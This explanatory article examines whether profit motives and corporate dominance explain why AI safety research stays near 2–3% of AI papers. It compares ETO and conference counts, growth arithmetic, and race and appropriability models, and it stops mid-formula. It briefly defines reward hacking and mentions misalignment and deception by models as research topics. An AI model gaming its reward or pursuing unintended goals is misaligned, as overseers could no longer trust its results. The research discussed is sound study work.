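# Do Profit Motives and Corporate Dominance Explain Why AI Safety Research Is a Small Share of AI Research?

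## The claim and its two explanations

AI safety research, which aims to prevent unintended or harmful behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, makes up a small share of published AI research. The usual figure is about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022. It comes from *The state of global AI safety research* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also gave about 2%, for papers at the top machine-learning conferences. In 2024, 25 academics, including Geoffrey Hinton, called on governments to act on AI risk and put the figure at 1–3%, according to the University of Oxford (2024).

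Two explanations for the low figure recur. The first is the profit motive. A company can sell a more capable system, while much of the benefit of a safer one goes to people who never pay the company for it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that profitability "depends more directly on capability than on restraint". The second is corporate dominance of the field. Companies employ much of the talent and own much of the computing power, so the topics they neglect are neglected across the field. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines the two explanations, arguing that industry dominates research on the most advanced systems and that the profit motive explains why its safety work leans towards tests before release.

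Either of these claims could be true without the other. Companies might underfund safety while universities still steer the field, in which case safety's overall share of AI research would barely change. Or companies might steer the field and fund safety generously.

### Safety, responsible, conventional and capabilities research

A standard example of AI safety research is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, describe it as an effort to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems that researchers could work on. These problems include reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not want, and robustness to conditions that differ from those in training.

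Responsible AI research deals with the ethical, social and legal side of AI, such as fairness, accountability and explainability. One example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of face-analysis software, which found that error rates differed by skin type and gender. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) count it among the studies of real products from which the field of AI ethics grew.

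Conventional AI research is all AI research that falls under neither heading. Most of it tries to make systems work better. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites two papers that show how varied this work is. In a 2018 paper, Nicolas Coudray and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise types of lung cancer in images of tissue. *Attention Is All You Need* (Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Both papers are conventional AI research, but only the transformer paper is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

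People who quote the 2% often overlook this last distinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that most of the other 98% of papers at top conferences focus on building more powerful systems faster. That may be true of the top conferences, but it isn't true of AI papers in general. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists medicine among the largest areas of AI research, and a hospital team that trains a model to read scans is not trying to build a more powerful general system.

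The line between safety and capabilities research is harder to draw. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates them by effect: capability research advances the frontier, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. That distinction works well in a mathematical model, but a real paper can do both. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that researchers first developed it as a safety technique and that it also made systems more helpful to users. They conclude that no clear boundary exists and that some work is both.

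Toner and Acharya had the same trouble classifying reward learning, the wider family of methods in which a system infers what people want instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote. Much of the work they found seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They counted it anyway but called it an awkward fit. Decisions like this directly affect the profit explanation, because the same evidence can show companies investing in safety for commercial reasons or neglecting it, depending on whether an analyst counts human-feedback training as safety or capabilities research.

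### Counting the papers

Researchers typically count papers without reading them all, using a database of articles, a classifier (a statistical model that sorts articles, usually by title and abstract) and the authors' stated affiliations. ETO's *Documentation* describes one such procedure in detail.

ETO starts from a merged database of more than 280 million scholarly articles and removes duplicates. A first classifier picks out the AI articles. ETO trained it on papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers and tag them by subject, then applied it to articles without such tags. A second classifier looks for safety articles among the AI articles. To build it, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each was relevant to safety. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough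 rules, most of them matching keywords, phrases or dates, used the rules to label a larger set of articles, and trained the final model on those labels.

Precision and recall measure how well such a model does. Precision is the share of flagged articles that belong, and recall is the share of articles that belong that the model flags. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) described an early version of the AI classifier and reported precision of 83% and recall of 85% for their all-subjects model. For safety, ETO reports 73% and 80%. This means that for every 100 true safety articles in the test, the model flagged about 109 articles, of which about 80 were correct and 29 were not. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in this test, but they may not elsewhere. ETO gathered its hand-labelled articles partly from places where safety work was likely to turn up. Safety work is rarer among AI articles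 in general, so wrongly flagged articles could make up a larger part of the total there.

Which papers the model counts as safety research depends on how people define safety. ETO includes research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, and so much of what others call responsible AI. It excludes general work on accuracy or efficiency and most work on privacy. Silva and Oduro instead gave a language model a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control, and they say this was their main design decision. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of conference papers, also used a language model and a narrow definition.

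| Count | Where the papers come from | What qualifies | How the sorting works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles or abstracts | Safety in a broad sense, including bias and explainability | Classifier that learned from hand-labelled articles and rough rules |
| Toner and Acharya | Clusters of papers linked by citations | Technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | Keywords, then human screening of clusters |
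| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety of highly capable systems; ethics and reliability separate | Language model with written definitions |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three machine-learning conferences, 2019–2026 | Safety of frontier systems; fairness, truthfulness and reliability separate | Language model with written definitions |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Companies with AI patents and 100 universities, 2010–2022 | Responsible AI | Classifier that learned mainly from conference papers |

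ETO would normally count a paper on racial bias in a language model as safety, Silva and Oduro would normally count it as ethics, and Ahmed and colleagues would count it as responsible AI. Percentages from different rows of the table therefore measure different things.

Searching by keyword alone produces cruder errors. Ahmed and colleagues found that a search for "fairness" returns a paper on sharing capacity fairly in WiFi networks, and they warn that keyword counts tend to overstate responsible AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a first-stage list that included "evaluation", "testing" and "control", which can appear in almost any technical paper, so a second stage has to separate the relevant papers from the rest.

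To find out who did the research, analysts look at the organisation each author lists. Suppose a paper has one author at Google and four at Stanford. ETO's *AI safety* page credits an organisation with every article that has at least one of its authors, so Google and Stanford would each get a full paper. Fractional authorship would give Google a fifth of a paper and Stanford four fifths. Delaney and colleagues searched arXiv for papers whose first author listed one of three companies, so this paper could have qualified only if the Google author came first. None of these methods records who funded the work, so a professor on a company grant still counts as a university author.

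Counts of published papers leave out unpublished research. This matters more for companies than for universities, because a company may have commercial or security reasons not to publish a result. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* raised this point when it reported the 2% figure, and added that large technology companies were publishing less than before.

### Share, growth rate and absolute gap

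People discussing the 2% figure mix up three quantities. The safety share is the number of safety papers divided by the number of AI papers in the same dataset and period. A growth rate is the change in a paper count divided by its starting value. The absolute gap is the number of non-safety AI papers minus the number of safety papers.

Safety can appear to be falling behind if we look only at the gap between safety papers and other AI papers, but catching up if we look only at growth. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 AI papers in one year, 20 of them on safety, and some years later publishes 2,000, with 60 on safety. Safety papers have grown by 200% and AI papers overall by 100%, so the safety share has risen from 2% to 3%. Yet the gap has roughly doubled, from 960 papers to 1,880.

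The share rises whenever safety papers grow faster than AI papers as a whole. But the gap between the number of safety papers and the number of other AI papers narrows only if safety papers grow more than 1/(2*s*) times as fast as all AI papers, where *s* is the share. At a share of 2%, that is more than 25 times as fast. A widening gap is therefore to be expected when a small field is part of a large and growing one, even if the small field is doing well.

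ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that safety research has grown much faster than the rest of AI research, from a much smaller base. It is therefore wrong to infer slower growth from its low share, though people often do. An explanation based on profit or corporate power has to account for the low level and the large gap without predicting slow growth, which has not happened.

### The causal chain

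Put together, the two explanations form one argument:

1. Companies gain less from safety research than from capabilities research.
2. They therefore put less money and fewer people into it.
3. Companies hold the talent, the computing power and the influence, so their priorities become the field's priorities.
4. The safety share therefore stays low.

The claim about gains rests mostly on economic theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to pay for research that would reduce harms when those harms fall on third parties (which economists call externalities), or are slow to appear and hard to trace. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a related result in a formal model, where the company that supplies the underlying AI model may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value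 of its safety work. However, Delaney and colleagues list real returns to a company from safety research, including a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation and more useful products. The claim can be true even if these returns exist, but only if they are smaller than the returns to capabilities research.

Studies of the depth and breadth of corporate research are the most direct evidence of how companies use their money and people. Depth is how much responsible AI or safety research a company does relative to its other AI research, and breadth is how many different questions that research covers. Ahmed and colleagues measure both for responsible AI, while Delaney and colleagues and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* look at which safety topics the leading companies publish on. However, these studies examine papers rather than budgets, and a low count is consistent with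 several motives. Results on responsible AI also may not apply to safety, since a company might neglect fairness and still work hard on keeping its models under control.

Whether company priorities spread to everyone else is a matter for studies of industry's weight in AI. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) argues that a growing corporate presence at the main conferences will affect the direction of research, and cites economic theory on how firms steer the work of their employees. Presence is much easier to measure than influence, and the argument depends on influence. A little arithmetic shows how much. If companies write a fraction *c* of all AI papers, the overall safety share is

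*s* = *c* × *s*<sub>companies</sub> + (1 − *c*) × *s*<sub>others</sub>

where the two terms on the right use the safety shares of company papers and of everyone else's. (Fractional authorship makes the split exact, because it divides joint papers between the two groups.) Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies write a tenth of AI papers and that everyone else devotes 5% of theirs to safety. If companies then published no safety research at all, the overall share would still be 4.5%. Neglect in the companies' own papers can explain a very low share only if companies write a large part of the literature. Otherwise they must also be holding down safety research at universities, by hiring away the people who would do it, say, or by setting the topics that win grants and attention. Owning most of the computing power or building most of the leading models does not by itself establish either.

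Global publication counts such as ETO's can show that safety's share of AI research is low and whether it is changing, but they cannot identify the cause. The same low share would appear if few researchers knew how to do safety work, or if most AI papers were applications in medicine and engineering, where safety seldom comes up.

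## How large the gap is and whether it is growing

### Global counts

ETO's figures cover three successive six-year windows. For 2017 to 2022, ETO counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety, and the yearly number rose by 315% from 2017 to 2022. Researchers published about 1.2 million AI articles of all kinds in the same period, and ETO put the growth in their yearly number at 121%. Safety research therefore grew much faster than AI research as a whole, and it also grew faster than each of the large subfields that ETO measured separately: computer vision (121%), natural language processing (104%) and robotics (54%).

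ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* shifted the period studied forward by a year, to 2018–2023. Researchers published about 45,000 safety articles in those years, and the yearly number grew by 312%, with an especially large jump in 2023. ETO still put safety at about 2% of AI research.

In the current window, 2019 to 2024, safety articles make up about 3% of AI research. This share is estimated from rounded percentages in the Research Almanac, ETO's public dashboard, which lists each leading country's number of safety articles and its percentage of the world total. Authors in the United States, for example, contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The other countries' figures narrow the total to between 55,000 and 57,500. The same calculation for all AI research gives 1.8 to 1.9 million articles. As a rough check, ETO also reports that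 nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up about 10% of AI research, which fits a total a little under 2 million.

| Window | Safety articles | Growth | All AI articles | Growth | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | about 1.2 million | 121% | 2.5% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | – | – | "about 2%" |
| 2019–2024 (reconstructed) | 55,000–57,500 | – | 1.8–1.9 million | – | about 3% |

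The trend continued in the current window. Safety articles increased faster than AI articles in all nine countries that appear in both of the Almanac's top-ten lists.

The number of articles on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO, and now exceeds 130,000. That growth is far above either of the worldwide figures for safety research, though it covers a slightly later period. Some of those articles are about safety. Still, safety research may have grown faster than AI research in general but more slowly than the part of it closest to today's leading systems.

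Article counts also understate how much attention safety research gets. ETO found that the average safety article from 2017 to 2022 had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Weighting articles by citations would put safety's share for those years at about 5%.

### What the growth rates imply

There are five yearly steps from 2017 to 2022. Growth of 315% means that the yearly number of safety articles ended at 4.15 times its starting value, and growth of 121% means that AI articles ended at 2.21 times theirs. The average yearly rates follow from the fifth roots:

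4.15<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 1.33 and 2.21<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 1.17

Safety articles therefore grew by about 33% a year and AI articles by about 17%, so safety's share of AI research rose by about 13% a year. On ETO's numbers, that share nearly doubled in five years, rising by a factor of 4.15/2.21, or 1.88. This factor doesn't depend on how growth was spread over the years in between.

Measuring the absolute gap requires yearly totals. The table below estimates them by assuming that both series grew at a constant rate and that their six-year totals are 30,000 and 1.2 million. Actual growth was surely less steady.

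| Year | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,200 | 130,000 | 1.7% | 125,000 |
| 2018 | 2,900 | 152,000 | 1.9% | 146,000 |
| 2019 | 3,900 | 178,000 | 2.2% | 170,000 |
| 2020 | 5,100 | 209,000 | 2.5% | 198,000 |
| 2021 | 6,800 | 245,000 | 2.8% | 231,000 |
| 2022 | 9,100 | 287,000 | 3.2% | 269,000 |

Anyone can replace these estimates with actual counts by using ETO's published labels, which mark every work in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, as relevant or not to AI and to AI safety.

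On these numbers the gap more than doubled while the share nearly doubled. How long would it take safety to reach 10% of AI research at these rates? Starting from 3.2% in 2022, the answer is

ln(10/3.2) / ln(1.33/1.17) ≈ 9 years

or about 2031. Starting from the published 2% instead, it would take about 13 years. By 2031 there would be some 118,000 safety articles a year out of 1.2 million, and the absolute gap would be about 960,000, more than three times as large as in 2022. The gap would keep widening until safety's share passed 26%, because only then would safety add more articles each year than the rest of AI research. At these rates that would happen in the late 2030s.

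This extrapolation illustrates the arithmetic but is a poor forecast, since few fields grow by a third every year for two decades. The current Almanac window allows one test of the first few years. If the 2017–2022 rates had continued, researchers would have published about 53,000 safety articles and 1.65 million AI articles from 2019 to 2024. The reconstructed totals are about 56,000 and 1.84 million. AI research exceeded the trend by more than safety research did, so safety's share rose to about 3.0% instead of the projected 3.2%.

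### Why the published figure stays near 2%

ETO's headline figure barely moved even though the annual share nearly doubles in the reconstruction, from 1.7% to 3.2%. This is mostly because ETO divides six years of safety articles by six years of AI articles. The early years, when safety articles were rarer, lower the pooled share to 2.5%. Each update drops the oldest year and adds a new one, so even if growth in the annual share did not slow, the pooled share would rise only from 2.5% to 2.8% to 3.2% over three windows.

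Rounding hides much of the remaining difference between the reported shares. ETO's subfield figures imply that the AI total for 2017–2022 was closer to 1.23 million articles than 1.2 million, so the safety share was 2.4%, which rounds to 2%. The "about 2%" for 2018–2023 is harder to reproduce. The 45,000 safety articles would round down to 2% only if the AI total exceeded 1.8 million. Yet the total for the next window, which replaces 2018 with 2024, when far more articles were published, is only 1.8 to 1.9 million. The 2018–2023 total was therefore probably lower and the share closer to 3%, unless changes to the database account for the difference.

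ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the removal of a commercial source, Web of Science, from the database behind the Almanac. The database lost roughly 7% of its publications, but ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on totals. ETO also replaced the language model underneath its AI classifier. This affects the counts of both AI research and safety research, because ETO considers an article as safety research only if the AI classifier has first identified it as AI research. The change log in ETO's documentation lists no revision of the safety classifier, so a stricter definition of safety is not what keeps the figure at 2%.

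For these reasons, growth within one window is more reliable than a comparison between two. For instance, the jump from 30,000 to 45,000 articles probably includes older articles that were added to the database late.

### Counts at the main conferences

The periods ETO covers end in 2024 at the latest, and its published shares are not broken down by year. The best source for yearly and more recent figures is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at these conferences from 2019 onwards, but not NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

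The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The first class is the safety of frontier systems, including misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The other three are truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale. The researchers published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can dispute individual decisions.

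| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,683 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,617 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,612 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,902 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,417 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,165 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 10,761 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 9,981 |

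Safety papers' share rose about 25-fold in seven years, mostly after 2023. Three quarters of all the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. The conferences accepted 3,344 more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and safety papers made up 374 (11%) of that increase. Even so, the absolute gap quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. The gap is smaller in 2026 because one conference is missing. Its absence should affect that year's 8.3% share less, because the three conferences have similar safety shares.

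The 25-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the 2019 count, which was only nine papers. If the model missed ten other safety papers from that year, the rise would be about 12-fold. The model may also undercount older work, because the safety class is for frontier systems and misalignment, and few people wrote about AI in those terms in 2019. A 2019 paper on making image classifiers robust to tampering could easily be classed as reliability, while a similar paper on a chatbot in 2026 would count as safety. If so, some of the growth reflects a change in subject and vocabulary. The topics fit this reading. Adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to make a system fail, was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, overtook it in 2023. Work on deception by models and on tests for dangerous capabilities started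 from practically nothing.

But no plausible correction of this kind removes the trend, and a separate count found almost the same one. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers). Both figures are within 0.3 percentage points of the other study's. However, about 59% of their papers come from the same three conferences as the other study's. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the two sets of instructions define safety similarly than that the result holds across AI research.

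Roytburg and Miller used a broader set of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers and demonstrations that appeared in the proceedings. They filtered these by keyword and then with a language model, which left 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords (2.8% of the total) and 609 that matched both safety and ethics keywords. Their total omits NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, which was one of the strongest years for safety in the other two counts.

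### Why the counts disagree

Most of the difference between ETO's 2% and the conferences' 8.3% comes from the years they cover. The 8.3% is for a single recent year, for which ETO has published no comparable figure. Over 2019 to 2024, the period ETO currently covers, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, a pooled share of 1.9%. That is below the 3% reconstructed from ETO's data, as expected, because ETO counts explainability and bias as safety and the conference study mostly doesn't.

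The definition of safety research can also affect whether its share appears to be growing. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), tracks responsible AI papers at six conferences with a keyword search that covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The number rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. But at the four general conferences among the six, these papers make up about 8% of the total, a proportion HAI describes as flat since 2019. If this were taken as the share of safety research, it would suggest that safety research has only kept pace with the field.

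The two results are compatible. Responsible AI is a broader category, and safety has grown quickly within it. Security and safety is now its largest part, with 641 papers in 2025, up 23% in a year. The two methods also divide the literature differently. Stanford HAI's keyword search found those 641 papers at six conferences, while the language model classified 744 papers as safety research at only three of them. The keyword search presumably counted many interpretability papers under transparency. Classifications based on whole abstracts are the better guide to whether safety research is gaining on AI research, because they sort papers by main focus instead of by the words in them.

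Safety's share also depends on which total it is divided by. ETO includes AI articles from any discipline, so its total takes in applications in hospitals, factories and farms. Stanford HAI counts only AI publications within computer science, which rose from 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. That is roughly 9% a year, about half the rate ETO found for 2017 to 2022, and growth in 2024 was only 6.3%. A smaller, slower-growing total makes safety's share appear larger and quicker to rise. The three conferences are narrower still. They publish little applied work, and their papers are the most likely to concern the methods behind frontier systems. Safety's share of those papers is closer to what people have in mind when they compare safety research with capabilities research, although it describes a small and unusually prestigious part of the field.

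### What the counts miss

All of these counts leave out research that never reaches a conference or a publication database, including results that companies choose not to publish. According to the conference study, workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts are a large part of safety work. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers on safety. They also caution that preprints are often the first outlet for safety research, and that their review excludes forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which are central to some parts of the field.

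ETO does better on preprints, since arXiv is one of its five sources, but it includes a research post on a company's website only if one of those sources lists it. Raising safety's share for 2017 to 2022 from 2.5% to 5% would take more than 30,000 missing safety documents, with none missing on any other topic. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out those on safety. The resulting database holds close to 4,000 papers. It under-represents work that isn't on arXiv, and the choice of starting papers biases it, but the field it describes is an order of magnitude smaller than the number of documents that would have to be missing. Missing blog posts therefore have very little effect on ETO's 2%, though they matter a good deal for counts that use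 a narrow definition.

That database has no matching total for AI research, so it can't be used to calculate safety's share. A yearly series for all of arXiv would complement the conference figures. The conference researchers have an experimental arXiv trend line on their website, but their main study leaves arXiv preprints to future work. Roytburg and Miller deliberately left arXiv out, partly because authors often post a paper there while they wait for a conference's decision, so the same paper could be counted twice.

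ETO's figures also leave out papers published only in Chinese, and ETO has lost access to many journals in China that earlier versions of its database covered. Including this work would more likely lower safety's share than raise it, because in the English-language data Chinese institutions' share of AI research is about twice their share of safety research. ETO says its definition also excludes most public policy research, even when it deals with AI safety. Counting AI governance as part of the field would make the figure somewhat higher.

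The classifier's mistakes could make the measured share too high or too low. It found about 80% of the true safety articles in ETO's test. If it does as well on the whole literature, a measured share of 2.5% means a true share of at most 3.1%, reached only if it never wrongly flags an article. If it wrongly flags one in every hundred other AI articles, the true share is 1.9%. The true share is therefore uncertain by about a percentage point, which is a lot relative to 2%, but safety is still a small part of AI research.

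Errors in the trend are harder to bound. ETO labelled its training articles using rough rules, some of which relied on publication dates. If those rules treated later articles as more likely to be about safety, they caused some of the measured growth. But ETO trained the classifier before the surge of papers on language models, so it may miss newer safety topics, which would hide growth. Delays could also hide growth. ETO warns that the latest two years in its database, when safety's share was probably highest, may be materially incomplete. The conference studies don't have this problem, because a conference's list of accepted papers is complete once it appears, and they show a steeper rise.

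### What remains to be explained

Safety is a small share of AI research both overall and at the leading machine-learning conferences. Worldwide, only about 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024 were about safety, even on a broad definition. Many of the rest apply AI in fields such as medicine, where companies rarely face a choice between safety and capabilities. That choice is much more relevant at the leading conferences, where safety on a narrow definition made up no more than 1% of papers until 2022 and still only about one in twelve in 2026.

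Safety research's share at the conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Companies wanted profits as much in 2019 as in 2026, so the profit motive alone can't explain the rise. Either safety research became more worthwhile for the companies that pay for it, or much of the growth came from people whose work those companies don't direct.

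## Why a profit-seeking company may underfund safety research

How much a profit-seeking company spends on safety research depends on what the research would earn or save for it. In economic theory, that return may be too small for three reasons: people outside the company bear part of the harm from an unsafe system, rivals can use published findings, and a company that spends time on safety can fall behind them.

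"Too small" here means less than the benefit to everyone the research affects would justify. A company may spend heavily on safety research and still underfund it, or it might spend the right amount while devoting only 3% of its papers to safety. These arguments imply that companies will neglect some kinds of safety research much more than others, but nobody can use them to work out the right share for safety.

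### Harm to outsiders

Markets can reward safety without help from the law under conditions set out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). Both the company and its customers must know how risky its product is, and the customers must avoid riskier products or pay less for them. A company that sells an unsafe product then loses sales and damages its reputation.

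AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers can't inspect a large neural network for faults, and even its developers struggle to. But even perfectly informed customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers the people in the car and also pedestrians, who had no say in which car anyone bought.

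The same split is common in AI. Courts use software to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial, and if the software is biased, the defendants suffer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images made without the subject's consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. In facial recognition, safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they bring in if nobody can hold it liable. Microsoft responded to this problem in 2018 by calling for a law that would require all companies to invest in such safeguards.

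Very large accidents are a further problem because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the company is worth $50 billion. However strict the law, the company can lose at most $50 billion, so if it cares only about profit, it will treat the accident as a tenth as bad as it is. That possible loss still gives it some reason to act, and as Askell and colleagues point out, a disaster that hits much of the population will also hit the company and its customers.

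All this assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, don't believe this, but they treat it as a worst case because concern for other people will usually push a company towards more safety.

### Findings that rivals can use

Appropriability is the extent to which a firm can keep the gains from research it pays for. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that a free market will spend too little on research for three reasons. Research is risky, a firm can keep only part of its value, and knowledge has increasing returns in use, so people can keep using it at little extra cost. He expected the shortfall to be worse for more basic research.

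Richard Nelson made a similar argument about basic research in 1959. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains that the problem also affects applied research, because other firms can free-ride on improvements to products and processes.

Suppose a method for detecting deception by AI models would cost $5 million to develop and would be worth $2 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $10 million, but the company that developed it would lose $3 million if the others could copy it for free. Each company would therefore do better to wait for another to pay. This example assumes that rivals can learn the method cheaply and that its inventor can't charge them for it. Neither assumption always holds, because companies can keep results secret and, as Nelson (2006) acknowledged in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic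 Research"*, inventors have patented some results of basic research.

Capabilities research also spreads to competitors, as the industry-wide use of the transformer shows, so this argument can help explain safety's low share only if companies keep more of the gains from capabilities research than from safety research. This is plausible, because a company can hide a better training method inside a product and charge for every use, whereas a warning about a new hazard is useful only once other people hear it.

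Yet the same difference gives companies less reason to keep safety findings secret. A company that publishes a safety method loses little of its technical lead, and if rivals adopt the method, they are less likely to cause an accident that damages the whole industry. The difficulty of profiting from safety research could therefore reduce what companies spend on it without reducing safety's share of the papers they publish.

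### Time lost in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop a powerful AI system. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more precautions always slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

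A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

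*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, but five teams still run a 60% risk. With two teams and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also learns the other's.

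The team that causes the disaster gets nothing, so it can't profit by passing the harm to someone else. A race can therefore lead a company to take fewer precautions even when it would suffer from its own accident.

When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take fewer precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment with human players. In two-player races, players chose unsafe moves when they fell behind. These moves paid more and brought faster progress but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying.

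The most doubtful assumption is that being first matters so much. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They add that AI development may be a race with no finish line. Such a race still rewards speed, but less so when the leader is far ahead.

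*Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) reports that internal resistance and ethical concerns delayed Google's response to ChatGPT, and that the company missed an early competitive advantage.

In the 2013 model, each team also decides only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes this as common in the earlier models and instead studies a race that unfolds over time. Results can change when companies adjust their decisions during the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

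In most of these models, teams give up precaution, such as testing a system before its release, which is different from giving up research. A discovery that makes precautions cheaper could help a company go faster, and a race might even encourage such research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that is more relevant to the safety share: when an industry splits into more competitors, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed.

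Companies in many industries value speed without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason drug companies don't is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make them pay for much of the harm they cause. So how much a race reduces safety depends on the rules around it, which the older model leaves out.

### A company's choice, step by step

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) adds a regulator to the model. Its introduction cites OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for a team working on long-term risks, but the model applies to any new product that might cause harm.

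A firm has one unit of resources. It spends a fraction *p* on investigating its product's possible harm and the rest on developing the product. The investigation publicly reveals the size of the harm with probability *p* and otherwise reveals nothing. Development succeeds with probability *F*(1 − *p*), which rises with the resources spent on development. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market.

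Let *A* be the firm's expected profit from a successful product if the investigation reveals the harm, and *B* its expected profit if the harm is still unknown at launch. The firm chooses *p* to maximise

*F*(1 − *p*) × [*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*]

The simplest case is *F*(*x*) = *x*, where a firm that spends 80% of its resources on development succeeds 80% of the time. Expected profit is then

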